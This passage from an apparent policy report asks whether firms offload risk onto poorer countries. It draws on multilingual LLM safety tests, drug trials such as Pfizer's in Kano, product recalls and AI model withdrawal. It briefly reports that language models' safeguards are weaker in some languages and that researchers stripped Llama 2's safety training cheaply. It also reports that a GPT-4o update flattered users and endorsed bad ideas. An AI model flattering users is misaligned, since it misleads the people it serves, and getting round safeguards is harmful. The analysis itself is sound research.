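Safety institutes and public bodies from countries including Singapore, Japan and Kenya have tested two newer, openly available models in ten languages, among them Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the exercise, which used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on five kinds of harm, including violent crime and privacy violations. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. Automatic grading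 of the answers was also more reliable in some languages than in others, so a developer that relies on it could miss failures in languages its staff cannot read.

Scarce data does not account for all the variation. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning and colleagues (2025) built a test of 45,000 items in 12 languages, from Hungarian to Malay, and found large differences even between languages with similar amounts of data. Unsafe answers are also not always dangerous. In *A Framework to Assess Multilingual Vulnerabilities of LLMs*, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested six models in eight languages and found weaknesses in the languages with little data, but judged that many posed minimal risk because the answers were incoherent.

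That is reassuring if the worry is a criminal looking for instructions, but not if it is harm to patients. Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* describes research in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, confused smallpox with syphilis and turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous pesticides".

Singapore helps separate the effect of data from the effect of law, because it is rich and has excellent courts. *RabakBench* (Chua and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 test items in Singlish (the local form of English), Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Existing safety filters, which are separate programs that screen what users and chatbots write, did much worse on them than on standard tests. Singapore's strong courts had not led to filters that worked well on local writing. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety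 Research* (Yong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found that research also paid little attention to languages other than English, even widely used ones. Weak remedies cannot explain that neglect, since many of those languages are spoken in rich countries with strong courts.

Weak law could still affect the languages in which a developer makes its chatbot safer. Suppose testing and repairing a chatbot in one language costs $1 million and prevents 40 harms of $500,000 each. If the language is French, ten of those harms might occur in France, where the company expects to pay 30% of the losses, and 30 in Senegal, where it expects to pay 2%. The work saves the company $1.5 million in France and $300,000 in Senegal, so it goes ahead, and French speakers in Senegal benefit from the company's liability in France. If the language is Wolof and all 40 harms occur in Senegal,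 the work saves only $400,000, so the company does not do it.

Courts as strong as France's would raise the saving from Wolof safeguards to $6 million, enough for the company to build them. But if a shortage of Wolof text pushed their cost to $10 million, the company would not build them even with those courts. Either weak law or scarce data could leave Wolof speakers unprotected, and an outsider who sees only the poor safeguards cannot tell which was the cause.

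Comparing languages with similar amounts of data would help show whether the law affects safeguards. Estonian speakers are protected by EU law, but there are so few of them that developers earn little from them. If chatbots handle medical questions more safely in Estonian than in an African language with as much training text and revenue, the courts are a likely reason. But Ghanaians who write in standard English use the language developers test most. If their chatbot is as safe as the one in Ohio, weak remedies have made little difference to the safeguards built into the model.

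## What do drug trials abroad show?

Critics accused drug companies of offloading risk onto poorer countries long before AI developers could face the same accusation, and drug trials have left far better records than chatbots do. The best-known case is a trial that Pfizer, an American company, ran in Kano, Nigeria, in 1996.

Kano was in the middle of an epidemic of bacterial meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain. Pfizer hoped to sell a new antibiotic, trovafloxacin (brand name Trovan), for children with the disease, and it needed clinical data for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its team treated 200 children at the city's Infectious Disease Hospital, half with trovafloxacin and half with ceftriaxone, the standard drug. Everyone knew which drug each child was getting. Five children died in the trovafloxacin group and six in the ceftriaxone group.

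With so few children, a difference of one death is almost no evidence of which drug was safer. The families said that many survivors were left deaf, blind, paralysed or brain-damaged, but meningitis itself causes all of these injuries, and Pfizer blamed the illness for them and for the deaths. Pfizer's doctors gave 33 milligrams of ceftriaxone, the comparison drug, per kilogram of body weight, well below the dose on the American label. The families alleged that the company did this to make its own drug look better. Pfizer said the dose was sufficient. If it was too low, the trial could have harmed children in both groups, and similar death rates would not reveal it.

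The families also said nobody had told them that their children were in a trial, or that free and effective treatment was available in the same hospital, according to *Research Misconduct in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*. Médecins Sans Frontières was providing that treatment, according to Hetland's *Abdullahi v. Pfizer & the Alien Tort Statute*. Pfizer said that parents had given spoken consent. The lead Nigerian investigator later supplied a letter of approval from the hospital's ethics committee, but the letter was a backdated forgery, and the hospital had no ethics committee in 1996. A Nigerian government panel called the study an "illegal trial of an unregistered drug", but its report stayed secret until the *Washington Post* obtained a copy in 2006.

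Pfizer had reasons besides weak oversight to go to Kano. Meningitis epidemics on that scale do not happen in the United States, and they end within months. The legal scholar Bard distinguishes research that has to take place abroad from research done there for cost or convenience, or to evade the home country's protections. Kano seems to fit more than one of these categories. The epidemic explains why Pfizer chose the city but not why the ethics review was missing. According to *Economics and industry do not mean ethical conduct in clinical trials*, Pfizer organised the trial in six weeks, when planning one in the United States would have taken a year or more.

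### Fifteen years from harm to payment

| Date | Event | Years since the trial |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | The *Washington Post* describes the trial | 5 |
| August 2001 | Families sue Pfizer in New York | 5 |
| August 2005 | A judge dismisses the case for the second time | 9 |
| Mid-2007 | Nigeria's federal government and Kano state sue Pfizer | 11 |
| January 2009 | An appeal court revives the families' case | 13 |
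| July 2009 | Pfizer settles with Kano state for $75 million | 13 |
| June 2010 | The US Supreme Court declines to hear Pfizer's appeal | 14 |
| February 2011 | Pfizer settles with the families in New York | 15 |
| August 2011 | The first four families receive $175,000 each | 15 |

The New York judge had dismissed the case partly on the ground of *forum non conveniens*, which would have sent the families to Nigeria's courts. A suit that other families brought there had already ended without a ruling on what happened. Then the Nigerian government sued for $7 billion and Kano state brought criminal charges. Pfizer told the appeal court that it no longer relied on the forum argument because of what the judges called "a tectonic change" in Nigerian politics, according to a news report that Rost (2009) reposted. The company had argued for Nigeria's courts when they seemed to pose little risk to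 it, which suggests that its lawyers, at least, paid close attention to how much each country could make it pay.

In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer*, the appeal court ruled by two votes to one that experimenting on people without their consent breaks a rule of international law clear enough to support a claim under the Alien Tort Statute. According to a case summary by CRIN, a children's rights organisation, the judges drew on texts including the Nuremberg Code, written after the Nazi doctors' trial, and a human rights treaty. They did not decide whether Pfizer had experimented on people without consent. The same claim would probably fail today because of the Supreme Court's later *Kiobel* ruling.

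Of the $75 million, $35 million went into a fund for participants, which comes to $175,000 for each of the 200 children. Delay greatly reduced the cost to Pfizer. If the company could earn 8% a year on its money, paying $175,000 in 2011 cost it the same as paying about $55,000 in 1996. In the earlier inequality, a 15-year wait therefore has the same effect as cutting p, the chance of having to pay, by more than two thirds.

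Still, the families were paid, and p was not close to zero. That would have been hard to foresee in 1996, because the payment depended on a newspaper investigation, a government willing to bring criminal charges and an American appeal that the families won. The damage also spread beyond the children in the trial. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* links the Kano trial to the suspicion of Western medicine that led northern states to suspend polio vaccination in 2003.

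### How often American inspectors visit

Kano was one trial, and it may have been unusual. *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), by the US health department's internal watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, gives a broader picture. It covers the drugs and biological products, such as vaccines, that the FDA approved in the 2008 fiscal year. Of the applications with usable location data, 80% contained results from abroad, and 78% of the people in the trials were outside the United States. One Swedish trial with almost 83,000 participants inflates the second figure, which was 57% for drugs alone.

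| 2008 fiscal year | United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Trial sites | 5,459 | 6,485 |
| Sites the FDA inspected | 102 | 45 |
| Share inspected | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The FDA inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, which had the fourth-largest number of participants (13,628). By Shavell's reasoning about offenders who escape detection, deterring a sponsor from cutting corners would take a penalty of about 143 times what it saved at a typical foreign site, compared with 53 times at an American one. These multiples overstate the problem a little, because inspectors choose the sites that enrolled the most people and the FDA can throw out a site's data.

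Few of these trials were in places like Kano, though. Western Europe accounted for 58% of the foreign participants, and Denmark and Norway were among the countries with no inspections. *Evaluation of Drug Trials in High-, Middle-, and Low-Income Countries*, a later analysis of 34 newly approved drugs, found the same pattern. Companies typically tested a drug in 20 rich countries besides the United States and in one lower-middle-income country. Only one of the 34, a tuberculosis drug, had a trial in a low-income country. Weak remedies were probably not the main attraction, since Germany, where remedies are not weak, hosted trials of 31 of the drugs.

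*A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes* (McGuire, Sellers and Muldowney, 2025) counted 2,836 routine inspections between 2017 and 2023, of which 827 (29%) were abroad, close to the 31% of 2008. These figures do not show what share of foreign sites the FDA visits. Foreign inspections fell to 37 in 2020, during the pandemic. Inspectors found violations in about 15% of visits abroad and 20% of those in the US. That is some evidence against the idea that foreign sites are careless, but FDA staff wrote the paper, and the agency normally announces these visits in advance.

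Bollyky (2026) told a US House committee that China's share of new trials had risen from 1% in 2009 to about 30% in 2024, and that early trials there run three to five times faster than in the United States at a third to a half of the cost. Speed and price are clear attractions. Insurance policy also matters: *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) attributes 43% of the growth in Chinese cancer trials to a reform of which drugs the state insurance system pays for. The reform created a bigger market for new drugs, which explains that part of the growth without reference to courts.

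In September 2026, after three deaths in Chinese gene therapy trials, FDA leaders promised more inspections abroad and warned companies against relying on data from sites the agency cannot inspect, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. An official told BioSpace that the aim was to prevent companies from cutting corners by leaving the country. The FDA can enforce this because drug companies must submit their evidence for its approval before they sell to Americans. AI developers need no approval to sell to Americans, so no agency routinely asks them how they treated people in Kenya.

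### India changes its rules

India attracted foreign drug trials and later tightened its rules. In 2005 it strengthened its patent law and began to let companies run trials there at the same time as elsewhere. Foreign trials and reports of abuse both multiplied. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Regulatory uncertainty hits drug trials in India*, one volunteer who joined a tuberculosis trial at 16 said she signed a blank form each time she was paid.

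On 30 January 2013 the Indian government made sponsors compensate trial participants for injury or death. Under the first version of the rules, sponsors had to pay even when an experimental drug failed to work, including to participants who had received a placebo, according to *Ethics Standards (HRPP) and Public Partnership (PARTAKE) to Address Clinical Research Concerns*. Later that year the Supreme Court briefly halted approvals of new trials. Investigators also had to record the consent conversation on video and could run only a limited number of trials at once.

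For deaths, the regulator set a formula:

compensation = B × F × R ÷ 99.37

B is a base of 800,000 rupees. F falls with age, from 228.54 at 16 or under to 99.37 at 65 and over. R runs from 0.5 for someone who was already gravely ill to 4 for a healthy volunteer. The family of a healthy 16-year-old would receive about 7.4 million rupees (roughly $105,000 at 2019 exchange rates), and the family of a gravely ill 70-year-old would receive 400,000 rupees. Nobody has to prove negligence, and a sponsor can calculate its potential liability in advance.

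The first version of the rule, however, could make a sponsor pay for harm it did not cause. If 30 of 100 cancer patients die during a trial because no drug could save them, a company that has to pay for those deaths is liable for more than the harm the trial caused. In the inequality, p is then above 1, and even a careful company has reason to leave.

Companies did leave, but many left before the rule existed. The regulator approved roughly 500 trials in 2010, 320 in 2011, 260 in 2012 and just over 100 in 2013, so about three fifths of the fall came before compensation became compulsory. Slow approvals and a growing political scandal are more likely causes of that earlier fall, unless sponsors anticipated the rule. Approval in India was not always slow by international standards. One heart disease trial, *The International Polycap Study-3 (TIPS-3)*, got permission there in three to six months,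 compared with about nine months in Canada and a year in Tanzania.

*Across Time*, a history of Indian trials, attributes the drop in 2013 itself mainly to sponsors' decision to wait until they knew what the new requirements meant, including those on compensation. It calls the reform an "over-correction". Liability therefore probably contributed to the drop, but the rules on consent, sites and liability arrived almost together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

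Later events in India suggest that sponsors could tolerate liability when it was predictable. In December 2014 the government narrowed the duty to pay when a drug fails. The New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules of 2019 kept compulsory compensation and the formula for calculating it, but required the regulator to decide applications within 30 working days for drugs developed in India and 90 for most others. PharmaBoardroom's *Clinical Trials in India* reports that registered trials rose from 1,508 to 5,807 in the five years to 2019. The registry includes academic studies that need no permission, so these figures are not comparable with the regulator's approvals. Most of the rise also came before the 2019 rules. In 2026 Bhatt reported in the *BMJ* that India had overtaken the United States as a place for trials, and that unethical practices still worried doctors.

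Australia is a better case than India for telling whether companies run trials abroad for speed or for weak liability. For 30 years, its ethics committees have approved most trials and the national regulator has only been notified, according to Takshashila Institution's *India is the Pharmacy of the World* (2026), which recommends that India copy the system. Australian courts are strong and injured participants can sue, yet companies often choose the country for a drug's first tests in people. Quick permission seems to matter more to them than weak remedies.

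### Heart stents reached Europe first

Similarly, American manufacturers for years sold new medical devices in Europe before they could sell them at home. The EU let private organisations certify that a device was safe and performed as intended, while the FDA also required proof that it helped patients, which often meant a large trial. European courts are not weak, so manufacturers were seeking easier approval rather than weaker remedies.

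*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) uses coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a blocked heart artery, to estimate what Europeans gained and lost. Between 2004 and 2013, European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average and American doctors from 11. When a stent reached both markets, Europeans had it ten months earlier. But only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published trial, compared with 85% of the FDA-approved ones. Those trials averaged 280 patients for the Europe-only stents and 1,313 for the FDA-approved ones.

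Grennan and Town used hospitals' purchases to infer how much doctors trusted each stent, then modelled the market under different amounts of testing. The last column below shows how far the chosen stent's benefit to the patient fell short of what was expected, in dollars.

| Testing before sale | Heart patients examined who get a stent | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | $1,096 |
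| EU requirements | 24.0% | $560 |
| EU requirements plus 12 months of US trials | 27.9% | $348 |
| EU requirements plus 24 months of US trials | 29.7% | $252 |

More testing also delays new stents and keeps some off the market. After accounting for both effects, they estimated that the EU would have gained most from trials 16 or 17 months longer than it required, which would have raised the total benefit by about 4% to 6%. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. So Europeans lost slightly more from early access than they gained. The estimate covers one kind of device, and both regions required proof of safety, so we can infer little from it about products launched without such proof.

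Two other results matter for AI. European doctors learned from the trials that the FDA demanded, and without those trials the total benefit in Europe would have been 6.4% lower. Doctors learned practically nothing from using the stents, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's outcome. A developer that launches a chatbot early in Kenya to find its faults will have the same problem unless it follows up what happens to users. Chat logs help, but they don't record whether someone ended up in hospital.

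### The placebo trials of HIV drugs

A company or government may follow every local rule and still treat people abroad worse than it would be allowed to treat people at home. Researchers argued over this in the 1990s. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that a long course of the drug zidovudine (AZT) cut the share of babies who caught HIV from their mothers from about 25% to 8%. The course cost about $800 and required a drip during labour, which most African clinics could not provide. Researchers therefore began about 15 trials of shorter, cheaper treatments, mostly in Africa and Asia, and in most of these trials some women received a placebo. American government agencies funded many of the trials.

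In 1997 Marcia Angell, an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argued that researchers were doing abroad what they could not do in the United States, where giving a placebo would have been unthinkable once a treatment existed. Other critics said the trials could have compared the short course with the long one. This comparison would have shown poor countries how much protection they lost by choosing the cheaper treatment, and every woman would have received a drug.

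The defenders, who included the heads of the main American health agencies, replied that the women would have received no treatment outside the trial, so the placebo took nothing away from them. They argued that a health ministry needed to know whether the short course was better than what it already offered, which was no treatment. If the short course did somewhat worse than the long one, comparing the two would not answer that question. Several American review boards had approved the trials. Testing treatments that Africa could not afford also seemed pointless to the defenders.

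The two sides disagreed because the defenders compared each woman's treatment with what she would have had without the trial, while the critics compared it with what the researchers knew to work. In February 1998 a trial in Thailand showed that the short course halved HIV transmission, from 18.9% to 9.4%, and the American sponsors stopped using placebos. Both sides could cite the result, the defenders because it gave poor countries a treatment they could afford, and the critics because about twice as many babies had caught HIV in the placebo group.

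The World Medical Association, which writes the Declaration of Helsinki, the main code of ethics for medical research, at first sided with the critics. The declaration's 2000 version said researchers should test new treatments against the best current ones and use placebos only where no proven treatment exists. A 2002 note allowed exceptions for compelling scientific reasons, and later versions added that participants must not face extra risk of serious or irreversible harm. No court enforces the declaration. In 2008 the FDA stopped requiring foreign trials to follow it and instead required Good Clinical Practice, an international standard for running trials. Davis, writing for a research ethics organisation, defended the change because the standard gives clearer instructions and regulators have more control over it, but admitted that the standard is less ambitious.

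An AI developer that gives Ghanaians a less protected chatbot could adapt the defenders' argument by saying that many of its users have no doctor to ask. But that argument relied on the long course costing $800 per woman, so it applies only to safeguards that are also expensive to provide abroad, such as protection in Wolof.

### Where an AI launch differs from a trial

Even the Kano trial produced a list of children, a record of what each one received and a comparison group. These let people argue about the dose years later and work out whom the fund should pay, though Pfizer asked for DNA tests first. An ordinary AI launch has no participant list or comparison group, and usually no ethics review. The Penda studies in Nairobi had all three, but they were medical research. If a chatbot's bad advice injured 200 people in Kano, they would probably never find one another, and the developer would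 hold the only records.

Trial participants also take a risk mainly for the benefit of future patients, which is why they have the right to refuse. Chatbot users get the product straight away and can stop using it. People who never chose to use it, such as someone shown in a fake image, are closer to the children in the Kano trial, whose families say nobody asked for their consent.

The difference between drugs and AI that counts most against offloading is in American law. A company needs permission before it gives an untested drug to anyone in the United States, which gives it a reason to start trials abroad. An AI developer can release a new chatbot to millions of Americans without asking a regulator, so it has much less regulation to avoid by launching in Kenya first.

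## What do product recalls show?

A company might be slower to withdraw a dangerous product in countries where it fears lawsuits less. Recalls are a fairly good test because companies announce them publicly and often sold the same product everywhere. By the earlier inequality, a company that counted only money would recall a product in a country if the refunds and lost sales there cost less than the claims and bad publicity it would avoid. The table gives the dates in four well-known cases.

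| Product | First withdrawal | Later withdrawal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA chests of drawers | US and Canada, 28 June 2016 | China, 12 July 2016 | 14 days |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 7 phones | Most countries, 2 September 2016 | China, 11 October 2016 | 39 days |
| Johnson & Johnson talc baby powder | US and Canada, announced May 2020 | Everywhere else, announced August 2022 | 27 months |
| Johnson & Johnson ASR hip implants | Worldwide recall, August 2010 | India's authorities act on it, late 2013 | Over three years |

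### IKEA's chests of drawers

IKEA's chests could tip over onto small children who opened the drawers and climbed on them. The American product safety regulator's recall notice (CPSC, 2016) listed four deaths involving the Malm range and another 41 accidents that caused 17 injuries to children. None of these chests had been fixed to a wall. IKEA had first tried a cheaper solution, urging American customers from July 2015 to attach the chests to the wall (Zillman, 2016, *Ikea Is Recalling 1.7 Million More Dressers in China*). After another child died in February 2016, American officials criticised the campaign and said that the Malm failed a voluntary industry standard. In June IKEA recalled 29 million chests in the US and 6.6 million in Canada.

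IKEA had sold the same chests in China but at first recalled none there. According to Sixth Tone's *Ikea Will Not Recall Dangerous Chests in China*, a spokeswoman said that the chests met Chinese standards and that nobody in China had reported an accident. The lack of reported accidents was weak evidence of safety. Goh (2016), in *IKEA to recall 1.7 million chests, dressers in China*, reported six child deaths for 36 million chests in North America. At that rate, the expected number of deaths from the 1.66 million chests in China was about 0.3, so even if they were just as dangerous, there was roughly a 75% chance of no deaths.

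On 7 July IKEA offered Chinese customers free wall fixings, but no recall. Wang's *IKEA recalls drawers deemed dangerous* (2016) reports that regulators in Shanghai demanded that the company take responsibility, and that a consumers' association in Shenzhen urged it not to discriminate against Chinese customers. The state news agency Xinhua accused IKEA of "arrogance". On 12 July IKEA agreed to a recall with full refunds. The pressure came from officials and journalists who could damage its business in a huge market, not from the threat of lawsuits.

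Customers in several countries with strong courts fared worse than those in China. IKEA left the EU, its biggest market, out of the recall. It told The Journal, an Irish news site, that the chests met every mandatory stability rule in the EU and that the North American recall was based on a local, voluntary standard. Denmark's government demanded an explanation, according to CPH Post's *Danish government demands to know why IKEA isn’t pulling dangerous dressers*. The broadcaster SBS reported that Australia's regulator had pointed out that its American counterpart had not identified a safety defect in the furniture.

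Weak courts can't explain why IKEA treated Danes worse than Canadians. Canadian courts also award much less than American juries, yet Canadians got the recall on the same day as Americans, probably because the two countries' regulators worked on it together. The size of American awards might still explain why IKEA acted in the United States first. In December 2016 it agreed to pay $50 million to the families of three children who had died, far more than a European court would have awarded.

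### Phones and baby powder

Samsung had a better reason for treating China differently. After some Note 7 phones caught fire while charging, it stopped selling the model and recalled it worldwide. But in China it recalled only 1,858 phones, which it had supplied for testing before the launch, and kept selling the rest because their batteries came from another supplier, according to IBTimes UK's *Samsung to recall 1,858 Galaxy Note 7 devices in China*. Chinese state television accused the company of discrimination, according to Android Authority's *Chinese state TV slams Samsung over Note 7 recall 'discrimination'* (2016).

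The second supplier's batteries turned out to be faulty too. China's regulator opened an investigation and counted 20 cases of overheating or burning, according to AP's *Chinese regulator* (2016). Samsung then recalled all 190,984 phones it had sold in mainland China, and Asia Times (2016) reported that it had called for a worldwide halt to sales earlier the same day. Samsung had also used the second supplier's batteries in the replacement phones it gave to Americans, and some of those phones caught fire. So Samsung had trusted the batteries in both countries, and it stopped using them in both at about the same time.

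Johnson & Johnson's baby powder fits the idea of risk offloading best. Thousands of Americans had sued the company, alleging that its talc caused cancer. In 2020 it stopped selling the powder in the US and Canada, where it said demand had fallen because of "misinformation" and a barrage of legal challenges. It kept selling the powder elsewhere, and by the time it announced the end of worldwide sales it faced about 38,000 lawsuits, according to KSL's *Johnson & Johnson to end global sales of talc-based baby powder*. The company called the change a "commercial decision" (Fortune, 2022) and maintains that the powder was safe.

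Scientists disagree about how strong the link to cancer is. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified talc as "probably carcinogenic" in 2024, although the evidence in humans was limited. But that doubt was the same in every country, so it can't explain why the company stopped selling in Canada and not in Britain. Lost sales, the r in the earlier inequality, can explain it, and the lawsuits probably caused much of the loss by publicizing the risk. But Johnson & Johnson treated North America differently from everywhere else, rather than separating countries with strong courts from countries with weak ones. British courts are strong too, and about 3,000 people sued the company in London in October 2025.

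### Hip implants in India

In 2018 a group of news organisations published the Implant Files, an investigation of faulty medical devices. *Hidden dangers*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, describes the case of Vijay Vojhala, a hospital equipment salesman in Mumbai who had an ASR hip implant. In late 2011 a surgeon he knew told him that Johnson & Johnson had recalled the implant more than a year earlier. Metal from it had leaked into his blood, and he said the resulting problems left him unable to work. By the time India's authorities acted, the company and its hospital customers had lost track of most of the patients.

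Johnson & Johnson replied that it had told the Indian authorities immediately, advertised the recall and hired firms to help surgeons reach patients, whom privacy laws prevented it from contacting directly. If so, the company recalled the hip in India on time, and the regulator and the hospitals were mainly responsible for the failure. Australia keeps a national register of joint replacements, which helped its authorities find the defect before anyone else and then trace the patients. Weak enforcement capacity can therefore delay a remedy even when the company treats every country alike.

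The payments were less equal. In November 2013 Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to some 8,000 American patients, or roughly $300,000 each. In 2019 it offered 67 Indian patients 2.5 million rupees each, about $36,000. Lower Indian wages and medical costs may justify part of the difference. But the Indian patients also waited more than five years longer, and the offer came after their government had drawn up a compensation scheme and the company had challenged it in court.

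Other device makers withdrew products from the United States last, or never warned Americans. Biomet, an American company, alerted surgeons in Australia, the UK and other Western European countries to problems with a metal hip in 2015 and 2016, but sent no alert to those in the US or Canada. It was apparently responding to what each regulator required rather than to where patients could sue. The FDA had not required a US recall because it had already published a general warning about metal hips in 2011. Andrew Chappell, a biology professor in Missouri, learned only in 2018 that the implant had weakened his bones, and his femur broke during surgery. Bayer kept selling Essure, a birth control implant, in the United States for more than a year after leaving other markets. It said it had left those markets for business reasons.

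### How thin the wider evidence is

Four cases that journalists made famous cannot show what companies usually do. The best broad evidence comes from medicines. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, traced medicines that companies or regulators had withdrawn since 1953. Only 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. Sixty-three were withdrawn in at least one African country, compared with 309 in Europe.

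An earlier study, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), examined 95 medicines that had been withdrawn in at least one country because of deaths. At least 16 were still on sale in some countries after two or more others had withdrawn them. The first known death from metamizole, a painkiller, occurred in 1952, but Norway and Sweden did not withdraw the drug until 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

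These figures fit the claim that dangerous products stay on sale longer where regulators are weak. They are much weaker evidence about companies' choices, because they mix voluntary withdrawals with orders from regulators, and some of the medicines may never have been sold in Africa. The evidence behind the withdrawals was also often poor. For 72% of the 462 medicines it consisted of anecdotal reports, so two competent regulators could reasonably disagree. For example, the diabetes drug troglitazone was withdrawn in Britain because of deaths from liver damage, while American regulators at first asked only for closer monitoring.

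Even regulators in rich neighbouring countries with similar courts disagree about which medicines need action. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared the French, Dutch, Spanish and British regulators. For 53 new medicines, at least one regulator had issued a safety warning or withdrawn the drug, but all four had acted on only 17. France acted on 50 and Spain on 21. Spaniards can sue, so weak remedies are an unlikely explanation for that gap.

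No one seems to have counted how many governments can order a recall. Consumers International's *The challenge of protecting consumers from unsafe products* (2018) surveyed 132 organisations in 100 countries, and 46% said their country's law required suppliers to recall unsafe goods. Two thirds said recalls rarely happened. The organisations volunteered to take part, and nobody checked their answers.

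*Emerging trends and challenges in consumer product safety* (2025), a report by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, suggests that 44% of countries may lack a product safety law. That figure is shaky because it is the share of countries that sent no information, 85 out of 193. Another 36 took part without reporting a law, so the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 63%.

A law also has to cover the right goods. UNCTAD's *Modalities for the implementation of the recommendation on preventing the cross-border distribution* (2022) warns that companies can take products recalled in one country and sell them in another that has not assessed them, and that some regulators have no power to stop sales. American law forbids exporting recalled goods for sale, but it does not cover goods that a company made and stored abroad. South Korea has a cheap partial solution, a system that automatically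 collects foreign recall notices and checks whether Korean online platforms still offer the products.

The OECD's recalls portal held more than 24,000 notices from 47 countries by 2020, but it was not built to test whether companies offload risk onto other countries. That test would have to match identical products across countries and record when the company knew about the fault. Governments also differ enormously in what they publish. ICIJ found that Mexico's health regulator had only ever shared information on two device recalls, while the FDA had published more than 26,000 in a decade. *Recalls of Cardiac Implants in the Last Decade* examined 39 countries and found detailed information from only 11 regulators in languages the researchers could read. A country with few notices might therefore have safe products, a weak regulator or a poor website.

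### The PIP breast implants

Recalls stop further harm, but people already hurt need compensation, sometimes from a foreign company. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had cleared for use in people. Up to 400,000 women in as many as 65 countries received them, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Success for women affected by PIP implants in recent French Court ruling*. PIP went into liquidation after the fraud was discovered in 2010, so the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had issued PIP's European safety certificates.

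In 2013 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay €53 million to six foreign distributors and 1,600 women, but an appeal court overturned the order, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. In 2017 the Toulon court awarded women €3,000 each in a second case, which involved 20,000 women in 14 countries, Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants* reported. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence agreed in February 2021, ruling that TÜV should have noticed that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). That May a Paris court also found TÜV negligent, AP's *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021) reported.

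The €3,000 was an interim payment. In 2023, thirteen years after the scandal broke, the court in Aix assessed the full losses of 13 women and awarded them between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

French courts therefore ordered a German company to compensate women in many countries, a better result than most victims in earlier sections got. The women needed a solvent defendant, lawyers shared among thousands of claimants, and EU rules that make a French judgment easy to enforce in Germany. Where a woman lived still mattered for claims on PIP's own insurance. A German woman who sought €40,000 from the insurer lost at the EU's highest court in June 2020 because the policy covered only France, according to DW's *German can't claim compensation over faulty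 breast implants* (2020).

People harmed by a chatbot would struggle to find a defendant like TÜV, because nobody has to certify a chatbot before launch and an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit, probably could not pay thousands of victims.

### Withdrawing an AI model

A furniture recall works only if owners hear about it and respond. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can replace it without users' help. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version for users everywhere, which took about 24 hours. Users in Ghana therefore did not have to wait for their own regulator to notice the fault.

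Most of the innocent explanations for a slow recall don't apply to a hosted model. The developer has no stock to collect and no patients to trace, and it usually runs the same model in every country. If it withdrew a faulty model in California and left it running in Kenya, that would be a choice. It could still argue, as IKEA did, that the product met local standards. xAI made much the same argument when it geoblocked Grok's pictures only where they were illegal.

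A developer could also leave a fault in place because it had not heard about it. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in a million each year. A country with 200 million users would have about 200 victims, enough to show a pattern, while a country with 500,000 users would probably have none. If the fault appears only in the small country's language, the developer may never learn of it. This is the same problem as the missing accidents in IKEA's Chinese figures, and a developer can reduce it only by testing in the language or asking users what happened to them.

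By contrast, a developer can't recall released weights once people have downloaded them. In August 2024 Runway, an American company, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, months after Stanford researchers had found pictures of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train it. Copies remained easy to find. A developer can publish a safer version, but users don't have to switch to it. People can also remove safeguards. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

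The harm then falls wherever the model's users or their targets live. A fraudster can use a downloaded model against people in Ohio as easily as people in Accra, so this does not offload risk onto poorer countries in particular. The harm is hard to trace to the model in both places because the developer has no record of what a private copy produced. An American harmed by a Chinese model such as Kimi K3 would also face many of the obstacles that the woman in Accra faces with a Californian developer, because Chinese courts have rarely enforced American judgments.

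Host countries get some benefit from model weights that nobody can recall. When the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, foreign users immediately lost access, for reasons unrelated to their safety. A clinic in Ghana that had downloaded a Llama model could have kept using it.

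## What do gaps in platform moderation show?

Social networks are the closest comparison to AI products, partly because the same companies run both. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, Google owns YouTube, and the developer of Grok owns X. Like a hosted chatbot, a social network is one service that reaches almost every country. The company decides how much to spend in each country on moderation, which means finding posts that break the rules and removing them or showing them to fewer people.

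### The Facebook documents

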